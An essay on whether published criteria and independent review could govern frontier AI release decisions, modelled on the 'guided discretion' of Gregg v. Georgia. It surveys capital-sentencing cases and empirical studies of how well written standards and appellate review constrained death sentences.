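# Guided discretion for frontier AI releases: published criteria and independent review on the model of Gregg v. Georgia

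## The two requirements of Gregg v. Georgia and what an AI release decision is

Under guided discretion, a person decides each case by judgment but must apply written standards. The term comes from American death-penalty law. In *Gregg v. Georgia* (1976), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld Georgia's new death-penalty statute by a vote of seven to two, four years after it had struck down the earlier, unguided sentencing. The two features of the statute that mattered most were that a jury could sentence a murderer to death only if it first found at least one circumstance from a written list, and that the state's highest court reviewed every death sentence.

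Companies that build the most capable AI models also make grave decisions case by case when they choose whether and how to make a new model available outside the company. Can published criteria and independent review govern those decisions too?

The comparison with Gregg is a proposal about how to design release decisions. Gregg interprets the Eighth Amendment to the US Constitution, which forbids "cruel and unusual punishments". The amendment restrains governments, not AI companies, so nobody could rely on Gregg in court to stop a release. The case is a useful example because legislators and judges had to work out how written rules could meaningfully limit a serious, irreversible judgment without replacing it. Scholars still dispute how well their answer worked.

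### From juries without standards to Gregg

Under the common law that the American colonies inherited, a murder conviction brought a death sentence automatically. Jurors who found this too harsh sometimes acquitted people who were plainly guilty. In 1794 Pennsylvania limited the automatic sentence to deliberate and premeditated killings. Many states copied it, but juries kept refusing to convict. In 1838 Tennessee let the jury choose between death and prison. Other legislatures followed, and none told jurors how to choose.

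Two prisoners challenged that silence in the U.S. Supreme Court's *McGautha v. California* (1971). One of them, Crampton, had killed his wife in Ohio. The judge told the jury that the punishment for first-degree murder was death unless they recommended mercy, and gave no other instruction specifically about that choice. The jury deliberated for just over four hours and did not recommend mercy. Under Ohio law, no court could reduce the sentence as excessive. Both prisoners argued that letting a jury choose between life and death without any standards was lawless, and so denied them due process.

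The Court disagreed. The majority thought it was "beyond present human ability" to identify in advance which features of a killing call for death and to put them in words that a jury could apply. It said that any list would be incomplete and might narrow what jurors thought about, and that general standards would be either boilerplate or obvious. The American Law Institute, a body of lawyers and scholars that drafts model statutes, had already published such a list in its Model Penal Code. Its drafters agreed that no formula could settle the question, but thought they could point to the main circumstances that a jury should weigh. The majority replied that such a list gave only minimal control and would not stop a jury determined to decide on a whim. Anyone who proposes written criteria for AI releases has to answer a version of this objection, since models, their uses and the people who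 might misuse them arguably vary as much as murders do.

Thirteen months later, in *Furman v. Georgia* (1972), the U.S. Supreme Court changed course by five votes to four. Each justice in the majority wrote a separate opinion. Justices Brennan and Marshall thought the death penalty always unconstitutional, while Justices Douglas, Stewart and White objected to how states then imposed it. Douglas wrote that juries had "practically untrammeled discretion" and traced this to McGautha. Stewart compared a death sentence to a lightning strike, because so many people convicted of equally bad crimes had escaped it. White saw "no meaningful basis" for distinguishing the few who were sentenced to death from the many who were not. The decision cancelled the death sentences of more than 600 prisoners.

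Stewart and White objected to a pattern of death sentences. A single sentence might look defensible on its own, but comparing it with others showed that the penalty was imposed capriciously. A company's release decisions could be capricious in the same way if it releases one model and withholds another of similar ability, even if it gives a plausible explanation each time.

Within four years of Furman, Congress and at least 35 states passed new death-penalty laws, and they read the decision in two ways. Some legislatures concluded that discretion itself was the problem and removed it. North Carolina made death mandatory for first-degree murder, and *Woodson v. North Carolina* (1976), which the U.S. Supreme Court decided on the same day as Gregg, shows how that law worked. According to the prosecution's evidence, Woodson waited in a car as lookout while a companion, Waxton, shot and killed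 a shop cashier. Two other participants pleaded guilty to lesser offences and testified for the state. One of them, who had been inside the shop, received 20 to 30 years. Woodson insisted that Waxton had coerced him, refused to plead guilty to anything, and went to trial. The jury convicted both men, and they automatically received death sentences.

Five Justices set the sentences aside. Three of them, Stewart, Powell and Stevens, held that Americans had long since rejected automatic death sentences and that respect for human dignity required someone to consider each offender individually. They also argued, more practically, that jurors who disliked the automatic penalty would go on acquitting, as they had for over a century, so the statute had merely "papered over" their discretion. Jurors would still choose between life and death when they decided guilt, with no standard to guide them and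 no way for an appeals court to review the choice. The three Justices wrote that Furman called for objective standards to "guide, regularize, and make rationally reviewable" the sentencing process. Justice Rehnquist, dissenting, thought the combined results were as freakish as anything in Furman, because the same defendant on the same evidence would lose his death sentence in North Carolina and keep it in Georgia.

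The practical argument also applies to decisions about software, although the argument from dignity has no obvious counterpart there. Suppose a company's policy automatically barred the release of any model that scored above a certain level on a test of hacking skill. The employees who design the test, choose how hard to try to draw out the model's abilities and interpret borderline results would then largely decide whether the model is released, and a reviewer might not think to examine those choices.

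Georgia read *Furman* the other way, keeping the jury's discretion but adding standards. Seven Justices upheld its statute in *Gregg v. Georgia*, but no opinion had a majority. Justices Stewart, Powell and Stevens wrote the plurality opinion. Justice White wrote separately for himself, Chief Justice Burger and Justice Rehnquist. Justice Blackmun agreed only with the result, and Justices Brennan and Marshall dissented. The plurality emphasized the guidance given to the jury and treated the appeal as an important additional safeguard. White relied more heavily on the appeal. He reasoned that the Georgia court would set aside discriminatory or freakish sentences if it did its job properly, and that Gregg had not shown it was failing to do so.

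Gregg's "two requirements" are therefore a simplification. Stewart and his colleagues wrote that the best way to meet the concerns of Furman was to give the jury standards to apply at a separate hearing, but they expressly said this was not the only acceptable way. They also warned that a state could copy the general plan and still not meet those concerns, for instance if its standards were too vague to guide anyone. On the same day the Court upheld two statutes that worked differently. In Florida the jury weighed aggravating against mitigating circumstances and advised the judge, who could override the advice with written reasons. Texas defined capital murder narrowly and then asked the jury a few set questions, imposing death if every answer was yes. Georgia's version spread furthest, at least in name. According to the New Georgia Encyclopedia's *Gregg v. Georgia*, a large majority of states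 adopted "guided discretion".

McGautha had claimed that nobody could write standards for imposing the death penalty. Stewart's plurality in Gregg answered that people had now written them, and pointed to the Model Penal Code. This met only part of the objection, because the McGautha majority had doubted that any list could identify the right cases for death. The plurality asked for less. It conceded that such standards must be somewhat general, but held that they still made a capricious sentence less likely. Release criteria for AI need to pass only this easier test, but a criterion fails even that if it rules out no release that anyone would consider making.

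### Georgia's procedure, step by step

After Furman, the Georgia legislature left its definition of murder as broad as before and added new limits at sentencing. Once a jury had convicted, the judge held a second hearing, usually before the same jury, at which both sides could present further evidence and argue about punishment. Splitting the trial let jurors learn things, such as a criminal record, that might have prejudiced them while they were deciding guilt. The prosecution could use only aggravating evidence that it had disclosed before the trial, while the defence had wide latitude in what it could present.

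The judge next gave the jury a written statement of the statutory aggravating circumstances that the evidence might support. An aggravating circumstance is a fact that makes a crime worse, and Georgia listed ten:

- The killer had an earlier conviction for a capital felony, i.e., a serious crime punishable by death, or a substantial history of serious assault convictions.
- The killing happened during another capital felony, an aggravated battery, a burglary or an arson.
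- In a public place, the killer knowingly put two or more lives in grave danger, with a weapon or device of a kind that can kill several people.
- The killer acted for money or something else of value.
- The victim was a judge or prosecutor, or a former one, and the killing was connected with that work.
- The killer hired or directed someone else, or acted as another person's agent.
- The murder was "outrageously or wantonly vile, horrible or inhuman" because the killer tortured the victim, showed "depravity of mind" or committed an aggravated battery.
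- The victim was a police officer, prison employee or firefighter on duty.
- The killer was in lawful custody or had escaped from it.
- The killer meant to prevent an arrest or to escape custody.

In a murder case, the jury could not choose death unless it found at least one of the statute's ten aggravating circumstances beyond a reasonable doubt. If it chose death, it had to name the circumstance in writing, and the foreman signed the finding.

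Such a finding allowed a death sentence but did not require one. Jurors could still consider anything else that counted for or against the defendant, and the statute did not define those other considerations. They could choose life imprisonment without identifying a mitigating fact or giving a reason, and the judge had to accept their choice. The state therefore needed a proved and recorded fact only to take the irreversible step. Applied to AI, this design would require a finding before a company released a model, but the company could withhold one without explaining why. It is fair to ask whether withholding a useful model should be so free of scrutiny, but that question does not arise from Georgia's design.

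The Supreme Court of Georgia automatically reviewed every death sentence, on an expedited schedule and in addition to any ordinary appeal. It had to decide whether passion, prejudice or any other arbitrary factor had influenced the sentence, whether the evidence supported the aggravating circumstance the jury had found, and whether the sentence was excessive or disproportionate to the penalty in similar cases, considering both the crime and the defendant. Lawyers call the last inquiry comparative proportionality review. If the court upheld a sentence, it had to cite the similar cases it had considered, and the statute provided for staff to help it collect the records of capital cases going back to 1970.

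The appeal court worked from the full transcript and a questionnaire of six and a half pages completed by the trial judge. The judge answered questions about the defendant and the crime, and also reported how good the defence lawyer had been, whether race had played a role in the trial, and any doubts the judge had about the defendant's guilt or about death as the right sentence. Defence counsel received a copy. The questionnaire gave the reviewers information that a verdict alone could not, from someone who had watched the trial but had not voted on its outcome. The court could then affirm the sentence or send the case back for resentencing. If it affirmed, the prisoner could still ask the executive for clemency.

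### Gregg's own case

Troy Gregg and a companion were hitchhiking north through Florida in November 1973 when Fred Simmons and Bob Moore gave them a lift. The next morning someone found Simmons and Moore shot dead in a ditch beside a Georgia highway. Police arrested Gregg in Simmons's car with the murder weapon in his pocket. He admitted the shootings and claimed self-defence. A jury convicted him of two murders and two armed robberies. Armed robbery was also a capital crime in Georgia at the time.

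Neither side offered new evidence at the sentencing hearing. The judge asked the jury to consider three aggravating circumstances: that Gregg had killed while committing two other capital felonies (the robberies), that he had killed for the victims' money and car, and that the murders were outrageously vile. The jurors found the first two and returned death sentences on all four counts.

On appeal, the Supreme Court of Georgia upheld the death sentences for murder because it found no sign of prejudice and judged them in line with similar cases. It vacated the death sentences for armed robbery because Georgia juries had rarely imposed death for that crime, and because the jury had counted the same facts twice, using the robberies to aggravate the murders and then the murders to aggravate the robberies. Gregg then challenged the murder sentences in the U.S. Supreme Court, which upheld them.

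The judges needed records of other cases to see that death for robbery was unusual, and they caught the double counting only because they knew which circumstances the jury had relied on for each count. If the jury had only announced "death" four times, as Crampton's jury in effect did once, the judges could not have seen that second error. Criteria and review therefore do more together than either could alone, at least where the decision-maker must record how it applied the criteria.

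Gregg argued that the new procedure was cosmetic. Prosecutors could still decide, without any standard, whom to charge with a capital crime and whom to offer a plea bargain. Jurors could still convict of a lesser offence, or show mercy to one murderer and not to the next, and the governor and pardons board could still commute sentences. Stewart and colleagues replied that each of these choices only removed someone from the risk of death, whereas Furman concerned the decision to impose a death sentence. White added that prosecutors would presumably be guided by the strength of the case and by what a jury was likely to do. Neither reply is fully satisfying, because if prosecutors select cases arbitrarily, even a well-guided jury sees only those cases, and the group of prisoners condemned may be as haphazard as before. An AI company makes comparable early choices when it decides which models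 are powerful enough to need a full assessment.

He also argued that several of the ten circumstances were too vague, since a prosecutor could say that any murder showed "depravity of mind." The plurality accepted that one could read the phrase that broadly, but relied on the Georgia court to read it narrowly. It noted that the state court had upheld a finding of "great risk of death to more than one person" against a man who fired into a church congregation, but had rejected the same finding where the killer had kidnapped a single victim in a car park. The state court had also struck out the words about a "substantial history" of assault convictions as too unclear. It had upheld a death sentence based on the "vile" circumstance alone in only one case, a torture murder. Much of the precision in Georgia's criteria therefore came from the reviewers, who interpreted them case by case after the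 legislature wrote them.

That made the argument depend on how the reviewers would behave later. The plurality judged the procedures "on their face", with only a few years of Georgia decisions to go on. The long record of capital sentencing after 1976 is a much harder test of the plurality's confidence in them.

### Confining, structuring and checking

Kenneth Culp Davis had already named these parts in *Discretionary Justice* (1969, reissued 2019), which gives a chapter each to confining, structuring and checking discretion. Davis was a scholar of administrative law who studied the everyday choices of police officers, prosecutors and agency officials. Confining discretion means setting its outer boundaries, so that some outcomes are unavailable. Structuring it means controlling how the official decides within those boundaries, e.g., by requiring certain evidence, an open procedure or stated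 reasons. Checking it means having somebody else examine the decision. Davis wanted to abolish discretion that served no purpose and to find the right amount of control, rather than the maximum, for what remained.

Georgia's ten circumstances confined the jury, which could not sentence a murderer to death without finding at least one of them. The separate hearing, the written instructions and the signed finding structured the decision, and the automatic appeal checked it, partly through a questionnaire completed by the trial judge. But once jurors had found a circumstance, the statute gave them almost no guidance on choosing between death and life, since Georgia, unlike Florida, did not ask them to weigh aggravating circumstances against mitigating ones. The design therefore depended on the required finding and the appeal to limit the jury's discretion.

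The terms "confine," "structure" and "check" separate questions that people easily confuse when they discuss AI companies. A rule that forbids release above a stated level of danger confines a company's discretion. A duty to run particular tests and record the results structures that discretion, even if the company remains free to release the model regardless of the results. An outside panel checks it, but the panel will have little to check against if nobody has written a standard or kept a record.

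### What an AI company decides when it releases a model

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time. The same model can draft a letter, write software and, unless its developer prevents it, help somebody break into a computer network. Several developers, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, have published safety frameworks, which describe how they assess severe risks and decide on development and release. These frameworks commonly define capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that call for stronger safeguards.

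Companies seldom release a model all at once. A new model usually starts in internal deployment, where the company's staff use it, often to write code or run experiments. Outsiders have no access yet, but someone could already steal the model, or the model could do damage while working on the company's systems. The company may next offer a limited preview to selected customers, researchers or government testers, whom it can identify and cut off. General access opens the model to anyone who signs up, through an app or a programming interface. The company still controls the service, so it can watch for misuse, tighten filters or withdraw the model.

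Publishing the weights is different because the developer cannot recall the copies. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who downloads them can run the model on their own machines, alter it and remove its safeguards. Some companies publish weights almost as soon as a model is ready, and others never do. A model can also stay in preview or internal use indefinitely.

A Georgia jury chose between two sentences, while a developer makes a series of choices about who gets access, through what channel, with which safeguards and how soon, and can revisit most of them. Georgia placed its appeal after the sentence but before the execution, which nobody could undo. For an AI model, the clearest equivalent is the moment before the company publishes the weights, but a preview or hosted service may also cause permanent harm, even if the company can end access.

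A company's chief executive or a small group of its senior staff usually decides whether to release a model, after hearing from internal safety teams and sometimes from outside testers. They are normally free to give those findings whatever weight they choose. In Georgia, the legislature wrote the criteria, a jury applied them, and judges who had taken no part in the trial reviewed the result. A developer that follows its own framework typically writes the criteria, runs or commissions the tests, interprets the results and makes the final decision, and it earns revenue if it releases the model.

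## How standards and appeal performed in capital cases after 1976

When the U.S. Supreme Court upheld Georgia's statute in Gregg, it had little evidence of how the new procedure worked. Evan Mandery, who spent five years researching a book on the subject, wrote in The Marshall Project's *It's Been 40 Years Since the Supreme Court Tried to Fix the Death Penalty* (2016) that he had found no sign that any Justice had considered social-science data. Researchers have since interviewed jurors, coded thousands of murder cases and traced what happened to death sentences on appeal. Their counting methods matter because several also testified for defendants.

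### Words that fitted almost every murder

The plurality in *Gregg* had trusted the Supreme Court of Georgia to read the phrase "outrageously or wantonly vile, horrible or inhuman" narrowly. In *Godfrey v. Georgia* (1980), the U.S. Supreme Court had to decide whether the Georgia court had done so. Robert Godfrey's wife had left him after he threatened her with a knife, and in September 1977 she told him by phone that she would not come back. He walked to his mother-in-law's trailer, shot his wife through the window and then shot her mother. Both women died instantly. Godfrey called the sheriff's office and confessed.

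The prosecutor told the jurors three times that the case involved no allegation of torture or aggravated battery. The trial judge reported in the appeal questionnaire that neither victim was physically harmed apart from the killing itself. The jury still found both murders "outrageously or wantonly vile, horrible and inhuman" and named no other aggravating circumstance. It imposed two death sentences, which the Georgia court affirmed.

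Six Justices voted to set the sentences aside. Justice Stewart wrote for four of them that "a person of ordinary sensibility could fairly characterize almost every murder" in those words. The trial judge had quoted the statute to the jurors without explaining any of its terms, so nobody could know how they had interpreted it, and the appeal had not corrected this problem.

The Georgia court had already narrowed the phrase's meaning. In earlier decisions it had required torture or serious physical abuse before death, promised not to let the phrase become a "catchall", and said it would approve only cases "at the core". It then approved Godfrey's sentences, although his case had none of those features. Justice Marshall, who agreed with the result, argued that in any case jurors had to hear the narrow reading too, not just the appeal judges. Justice White dissented because he thought the state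 court was interpreting its own law responsibly and the Justices should not interfere.

The wording stayed in the statute, and a separate opinion in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Davis v. Georgia* (1981) said it still "openly invites the jury" to choose death in every murder case. A second jury sentenced Godfrey to death in 1981, and federal courts later set that sentence aside too.

### A threshold with nothing behind it

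Georgia's jurors had almost no guidance once they had found an aggravating circumstance. In *Zant v. Stephens* (1983), the U.S. Supreme Court considered whether *Furman* permitted this.

Stephens had escaped from a county jail and, with an accomplice, killed a man who interrupted them during a burglary. The jury found that he had a prior capital felony conviction and a "substantial history" of serious assault convictions, and that he was an escapee. While his appeal was pending, the Georgia Supreme Court struck down the "substantial history" wording as too vague in another case. Stephens argued that his death sentence was therefore invalid, since the jurors might have chosen life imprisonment without that finding.

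The U.S. Supreme Court asked the Georgia Supreme Court to explain the purpose of finding an aggravating circumstance. The Georgia court replied that one such finding makes a murderer eligible for death and that further findings make no difference. Once the defendant is eligible, the jury has "absolute discretion" to be merciful.

Seven Justices accepted this and upheld the sentence. They required any aggravating circumstance to "genuinely narrow" the group of murderers eligible for the death penalty and to reasonably justify a harsher sentence than other murderers receive. Justice Marshall argued in dissent that the Court had gone back on Gregg, because the actual choice between life and death was again unguided.

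The jury's written findings helped the state because they let the Court see that two valid grounds remained. If the jurors had said only that they found at least one aggravating circumstance, older precedent would have required the Court to set the sentence aside, since the jurors might have relied only on the invalid one. A company that records which criteria it applied, and how, gains the same protection if a reviewer later rejects one of them.

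Once the list serves only as a threshold, its value depends on how many murders it keeps out.

### Lists that kept almost nobody out

Abel Hidalgo, whom an Arizona jury had sentenced to death, tried to show that the state's list of aggravating circumstances excluded hardly any first-degree murders from eligibility for the death penalty. Public records from Maricopa County covered 866 first-degree murder cases between 2002 and 2012, and 856 of them had at least one aggravating circumstance. Arizona's definition of first-degree murder did little to narrow eligibility either, because it covered every premeditated killing and any death in the course of 22 other felonies, including transporting marijuana for sale.

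The Arizona Supreme Court assumed that Hidalgo's numbers were right but rejected his claim. It pointed to other safeguards, such as the requirement of proof beyond a reasonable doubt, automatic appeals and the jury's duty to consider mitigating evidence. It also seemed to suggest that prosecutors narrowed the group of defendants eligible for death by seeking the penalty only in the worst cases. Justice Breyer, writing for four Justices in *Hidalgo v. Arizona* (2018), answered that the legislature must do the narrowing in the statute, but he agreed that the U.S. Supreme Court should not hear the case yet. The trial court had refused Hidalgo a hearing, so no expert or judge had tested the figures, and they did not show which circumstances accounted for the 856 cases.

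Arizona had extended its list from ten circumstances to fourteen since Hidalgo's crime, with additions that include killing with a remote stun gun and killing in a "cold, calculated manner". But Hidalgo maintained that about 98% of the cases qualified under either version. If so, the additions made almost no difference, because the original ten circumstances already covered nearly every case.

Part of the explanation is that any single circumstance is enough to allow a death sentence, and several describe very common features of murder. Lawyers at the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, which represented many condemned prisoners, noticed this in Georgia's law before Gregg was decided. In *Gregg v. Georgia Brief Amicus Curiae* (Greenberg, Nabrit and colleagues, 1975), they considered the circumstance of killing for money. Another circumstance already covered contract killing, and a third covered murder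 during armed robbery, so the one about money had no obvious limit.

Colorado provides the most detailed count. In *Death Eligibility in Colorado*, Marceau, Kamin and Foglia (2013) examined first-degree murders from 1999 to 2010 (544 cases, according to UPI 2012) and found that over 90% were eligible for the death penalty. They read each file and asked whether an appeal court would uphold a jury's finding of an aggravating circumstance on that evidence. This test is generous, since a jury might well not have made that finding, but it is the relevant one for measuring how far the statute itself limited anyone.

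*Hidalgo v. Arizona and Non-Narrowing Challenges* (Kamin and Marceau, 2020) extended the period to 2015. Of 876 first-degree murders, 795 had at least one of the state's 17 aggravating circumstances and no other bar to a death sentence. Prosecutors sought death in 27 of those 795 cases and pursued it through the final sentencing hearing in seven. Three defendants were sentenced to death. The statute had excluded 81 cases, and discretionary decisions had spared the defendants in another 792.

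That left most of the choice to prosecutors, and the statute gave them no standard for making it. Beardsley, Kamin and colleagues (2015), in *Disquieting Discretion*, found that Colorado prosecutors were more likely to seek death against non-white defendants, and more likely to seek it in one judicial district, even after allowing for differences in how often each group committed eligible murders. An earlier study, described in LSE's *How social science helped end the death penalty in Colorado* (2020), found that from 1980 to 1999 white people made up 54% of homicide victims but almost 82% of victims in cases where prosecutors sought death. Those percentages are not adjusted for the kind of killing.

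Defendants used the Colorado study in more than a dozen cases. According to Kamin and Marceau, prosecutors rarely disputed their coding when shown it, yet every challenge failed in the trial courts. No appeal court had ruled on a challenge by the time Colorado abolished the death penalty for new crimes in 2020. The requirement that a list of aggravating factors "genuinely narrow" the group of defendants eligible for death therefore remained law throughout but had very little effect in Colorado.

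### What jurors made of their instructions

The person who applies a criterion also has to understand it. The Capital Jury Project, a group of university researchers, interviewed about 1,200 people who had sat on capital juries, for three to four hours each. The plan, described in Bowers's *The Capital Jury Project*, was to interview 80 to 120 jurors in each of 14 states.

In a 2003 summary, Bowers and his colleague Wanda Foglia reported that about half the jurors had decided on the punishment before the sentencing hearing began. Nearly half did not realize that they could consider any mitigating evidence they liked, and more than four in ten believed that the law required death if the murder was heinous, though no state's law did. Because these jurors thought a death sentence was mandatory when it was only permitted, a standard meant to limit death sentences made them more likely to impose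 one.

Foglia (2024) reported, in evidence prepared for a Kansas case, that the project found the same kinds of misunderstanding under every type of statute, whether it told jurors to weigh circumstances, gave them a threshold as Georgia did, or asked them set questions. This suggests that better drafting may not help. The psychologist Craig Haney, reviewing this and other research, wrote of "confusion, misunderstanding, and even chaos" in the jury room. A 2010 report by Bowers, Foglia and two colleagues went further and concluded that jurors "cannot be successfully directed" by guidelines in capital sentencing decisions (quoted in the Death Penalty Information Center's *Misunderstandings by Jurors Undermines Constitutionality of Death Penalty*).

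That conclusion is stronger than the interviews can support. Jurors described their reasoning from memory, after they had time to justify it to themselves. The project also had no comparable interviews with unguided jurors from before Furman, so its interviews could not show whether poor instructions were still better than none.

The law professor Joseph Hoffmann found from interviews in Indiana that many jurors tried to avoid feeling personally responsible for the sentence. Written standards can make this easier, because a juror who believes the law dictated the answer does not have to feel responsible for it. Corporate executives, unlike jurors, have expert staff to explain a policy to them, but they may be just as glad to say that a model met the criteria, even when the criteria left the decision to them.

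### An appeal that seldom compared

The Legal Defense Fund's brief, by Greenberg and colleagues, had predicted that appeal would merely ratify whatever juries did. It argued that the Georgia court saw only death sentences, so it could never correct the arbitrary mercy in other cases that made those sentences exceptional. It also argued that the court had no principle for deciding when a sentence was excessive, and so had little more than its own discretion to rely on when reviewing the jury's. Finally, it argued that the court usually repeated the words of the statute and listed supposedly similar cases without explaining how they resembled the one before it.

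Under the new statute, the court had reversed one death sentence, for a man convicted of rape, because it was out of line with others, and had upheld 14 others. Over the same period it had reversed three for procedural errors at the sentencing hearing. The numbers are small and come from an advocate's brief, but the contrast between the two kinds of reversal anticipates much of what followed.

In *Pulley v. Harris* (1984), the U.S. Supreme Court held by seven votes to two that the Constitution does not require a state court to compare a death sentence with the sentences in similar cases. California, where the case arose, had no such requirement. Justice White, who had relied heavily on Georgia's appellate review in *Gregg*, wrote the opinion. He acknowledged that a system with too few other checks might need the comparison, but thought California's was adequate without it. Several states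 later dropped comparative review from their statutes, though Georgia kept it.

The proportionality review that Georgia kept had become thin by 2008, when the U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear *Walker v. Georgia*. Artemus Walker, a black man who had killed a white man, Lynwood Gresham, claimed that the state court had failed to make a meaningful comparison with other cases and to enforce the statute's reporting requirements. Stevens (2008) agreed with the decision not to hear the case because Walker had not properly raised the claim in the state courts. But he published a statement calling the Georgia court's work "utterly perfunctory", as the ABA Journal's *Ga. Defense Lawyers Accept Justice Stevens’ Implied Invitation* reported. The court's proportionality review was one paragraph followed by a list of other death sentences, and it did not mention the numerous similar killers who had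 received life sentences.

Stevens co-wrote the plurality opinion in *Gregg* and later wrote the Court's opinion in *Zant*, where he quoted the Georgia court's assurance that it looked at similar cases in which juries had *not* imposed death. A reviewer that compares a death sentence only with other death sentences will nearly always find it normal. *Walker v. Georgia* (Stevens and Thomas, 2008) also shows that the state court had neglected to enforce a reporting requirement, so the information it received had declined along with its comparison of cases.

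Justice Thomas (2008), in *Walker v. Georgia*, replied that Walker had received the same review the Court had endorsed in earlier cases. He may well have been right about the law. After *Pulley*, states did not have to compare sentences at all, so a poor comparison could hardly violate the Constitution, and nobody else could require more.

### Two-thirds of sentences overturned

Reviewing courts overturned many death sentences. *A Broken System* (James Liebman, Jeffrey Fagan and Valerie West, 2000) traced American death sentences imposed between 1973 and 1995 through three stages of court review. State high courts overturned 41% of the sentences they reviewed on direct appeal. At the next stage, where prisoners can bring new evidence of what went wrong at trial, state courts overturned about 10% of the remaining sentences. Federal courts then overturned 40% of those that reached them.

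Out of every 100 death sentences, 41 were overturned at the first stage, about six of the remaining 59 at the second, and about 21 of the remaining 53 at the third, for a total of 68. The total is an estimate of how many would be overturned if every sentence went through all three stages, which many had not yet done. The most common reasons for reversal after the direct appeal included incompetent defence lawyers and evidence that police or prosecutors had withheld. Among defendants whose retrial outcomes could be traced after a second-stage reversal, 82% received a lesser sentence or none, including 7% whom juries found not guilty.

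Critics of the study objected to the word "broken". Barry Latzer and James Cauthen pointed out that most reversals cancelled only the sentence and left the conviction standing, so the 68% figure was a poor measure of how often the wrong person had been condemned. Others argued that judges had changed the rules after many of the trials, and that a trial that followed the law of its day was not defective in the ordinary sense. Defenders of capital punishment could also read the result as a sign that courts were examining death sentences with unusual care and correcting the bad ones before execution.

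This last argument is strong. A reviewer that never reversed anyone would look much worse, and most of the retried defendants in Liebman's sample were better off because of the review. But if review overturns two-thirds of death sentences, something is wrong at trial, and the reviewers have probably missed some errors too. How reassuring the figure is depends on whether the sentences that survived were sound, which reversal rates cannot show.

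The Marshall Project's *How The Death Penalty At 50 Is Far More Broken* (2026) updates the count to more than 9,000 death sentences. Courts have thrown out more than a third of them, and states have executed fewer than one in five of those condemned. The reversal rate is lower than Liebman's partly because its total includes prisoners whose appeals are unfinished and those who died or had their sentences commuted first. Courts freed about one person in 50 because of evidence of innocence. Review is also slow. People executed in 2025 had waited almost 27 years on average, compared with 12 years three decades earlier.

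Together, these studies qualify the Legal Defense Fund's prediction. Judges reversed very often when shown a defect in a particular trial, but seldom because a sentence was out of line with others, which was the complaint in Furman that had prompted the reform.

### The victim's race

David Baldus, Charles Pulaski and George Woodworth, working outside the courts, carried out the fullest test of whether Georgia treated like cases alike. They collected data on more than 2,000 murder cases from the 1970s. Of the defendants who had killed white people, 11% were sentenced to death, compared with 1% of those who had killed black people. The researchers recorded up to 230 facts about each case to check whether differences between the killings explained this gap. In a statistical model that allowed for 39 non-racial factors, the odds of a death sentence were still 4.3 times as high when the victim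 was white. The defendant's race made little difference in that model.

The victim's race had the most influence where juries had the most discretion. In the worst cases juries tended to impose death whoever the victim was, and in the mildest they almost never did, so the standards and the evidence seem to have controlled the outcome in these easy cases. In the middle range, where the facts did not settle the matter, the death sentence rate was 34% when the victim was white and 14% when the victim was black.

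Warren McCleskey, a black man sentenced to death for killing a white police officer during a robbery, relied on this study in *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987). He lost 5–4. Justice Powell assumed that the statistics were valid but held that McCleskey had to prove that someone in his own case had acted with discriminatory purpose. He wrote that the study showed at most "a discrepancy that appears to correlate with race", and that some disparity was unavoidable in any system that leaves room for discretion and mercy. He also worried that if the Court accepted the argument, defendants could use similar statistics to challenge every other kind of sentence. Justice Brennan's dissent called this last worry a fear of "too much justice". Powell later told his biographer that he would change his vote.

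Powell's reasoning is a warning for anyone who borrows Georgia's design. The Court held that it could presume McCleskey's sentence was not freakish because it had come out of the guided procedure. The Justices had approved that procedure in 1976 because they expected it to produce consistent results, and the Court later used it as a reason to discount evidence about its results.

### Verdicts on the whole experiment

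Justice Blackmun had voted to uphold Georgia's statute in 1976. In 1994, dissenting from the Court's refusal to hear the case of a Texas prisoner named Callins, he wrote that he would no longer "tinker with the machinery of death". He had come to think that the Court was demanding two incompatible things. Furman required consistency, which means limiting what jurors may take into account, but later cases required jurors to consider anything about the defendant that might favour mercy. He argued that no rule could satisfy both requirements, and that a state that could not satisfy both should not execute anyone.

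Justice Scalia agreed with Blackmun that the two demands conflicted, but he argued that the Constitution's text plainly contemplates capital punishment, so if the Court's doctrines made it impossible, the doctrines were at fault. He also thought Blackmun had chosen one of the less brutal murders, and pointed to a pending case in which men had raped and killed an eleven-year-old girl. Henry McCollum, one of the men sentenced to death for that crime, left prison in 2014 after DNA evidence cleared him.

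The conflict is less severe for a company that releases software, since it does not have to give any model an individual hearing. But it will want to consider unusual circumstances, and every exception it allows for them makes its decisions harder to compare.

In 2009 the American Law Institute withdrew the section of its Model Penal Code that the Gregg plurality had cited as proof that people could write standards for the death penalty. The institute cited "intractable institutional and structural obstacles" to running even a minimally adequate system, but took no position on whether states should abolish the penalty. It had commissioned a study from Carol and Jordan Steiker, two law professors who had argued since the 1990s that the Court's rules controlled very little but were elaborate enough to reassure jurors, judges and the public that somebody was in control.

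The claim that the rules reassured Americans about the death penalty is hard to prove, since nobody can observe what Americans would have thought without the rules. *McCleskey* and Hoffmann's interviews fit the claim well, but more recent history fits it less well. *Capital Punishment at a Constitutional Crossroads* (Steiker and Steiker, 2026) reports that new death sentences fell from 151 in 2003 to 21 in 2022, and that eleven states abolished the penalty over roughly the same period. If the rules did make Americans comfortable with executions, they did not stay comfortable. The Steikers attribute much of the decline to defence lawyers who learned to present mitigating evidence better and to litigation over lethal injection, which raised the cost of capital cases.

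Jordan Steiker himself has given a more generous account of the Court's intervention. In Harvard Law School's *The end of the death penalty*, he said that Furman made states rethink how they used the death penalty, and that practice changed substantially over time. The post-Furman statutes introduced a separate sentencing hearing, which gave defence lawyers a chance to be heard.

The assessments published for Gregg's fiftieth anniversary are harsher, though they come largely from the penalty's critics. According to the Death Penalty Information Center's *DPI's 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026), the data show neither the consistency nor the fairness that the Court promised. Conservatives Concerned's *Statement* (2026) lists waste, inaccuracy and bias after five decades of adjustments. Frank Baumgartner, a political scientist who helped assemble the data for The Marshall Project, said that every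 flaw the reformers tried to fix remains and that new ones have appeared, such as decades of waiting.

### Three ways for a release rule to fail

A set of criteria may exclude nothing, even if each one seems reasonable. Every item on Arizona's list described something that could plausibly make a murder worse, and the weakness became visible only when somebody applied the whole list to 866 real cases. A company could test a draft policy the same way, by applying it to models that it and its rivals have already released and counting how many it would have stopped or delayed. The effect of adding criteria depends on whether a model has to meet all of them. In Georgia any one circumstance made a defendant eligible for a death sentence, so each addition could only expand eligibility. Adding release criteria would likewise loosen a policy that lets the company choose which ones to satisfy, but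 would tighten one that requires a model to meet them all.

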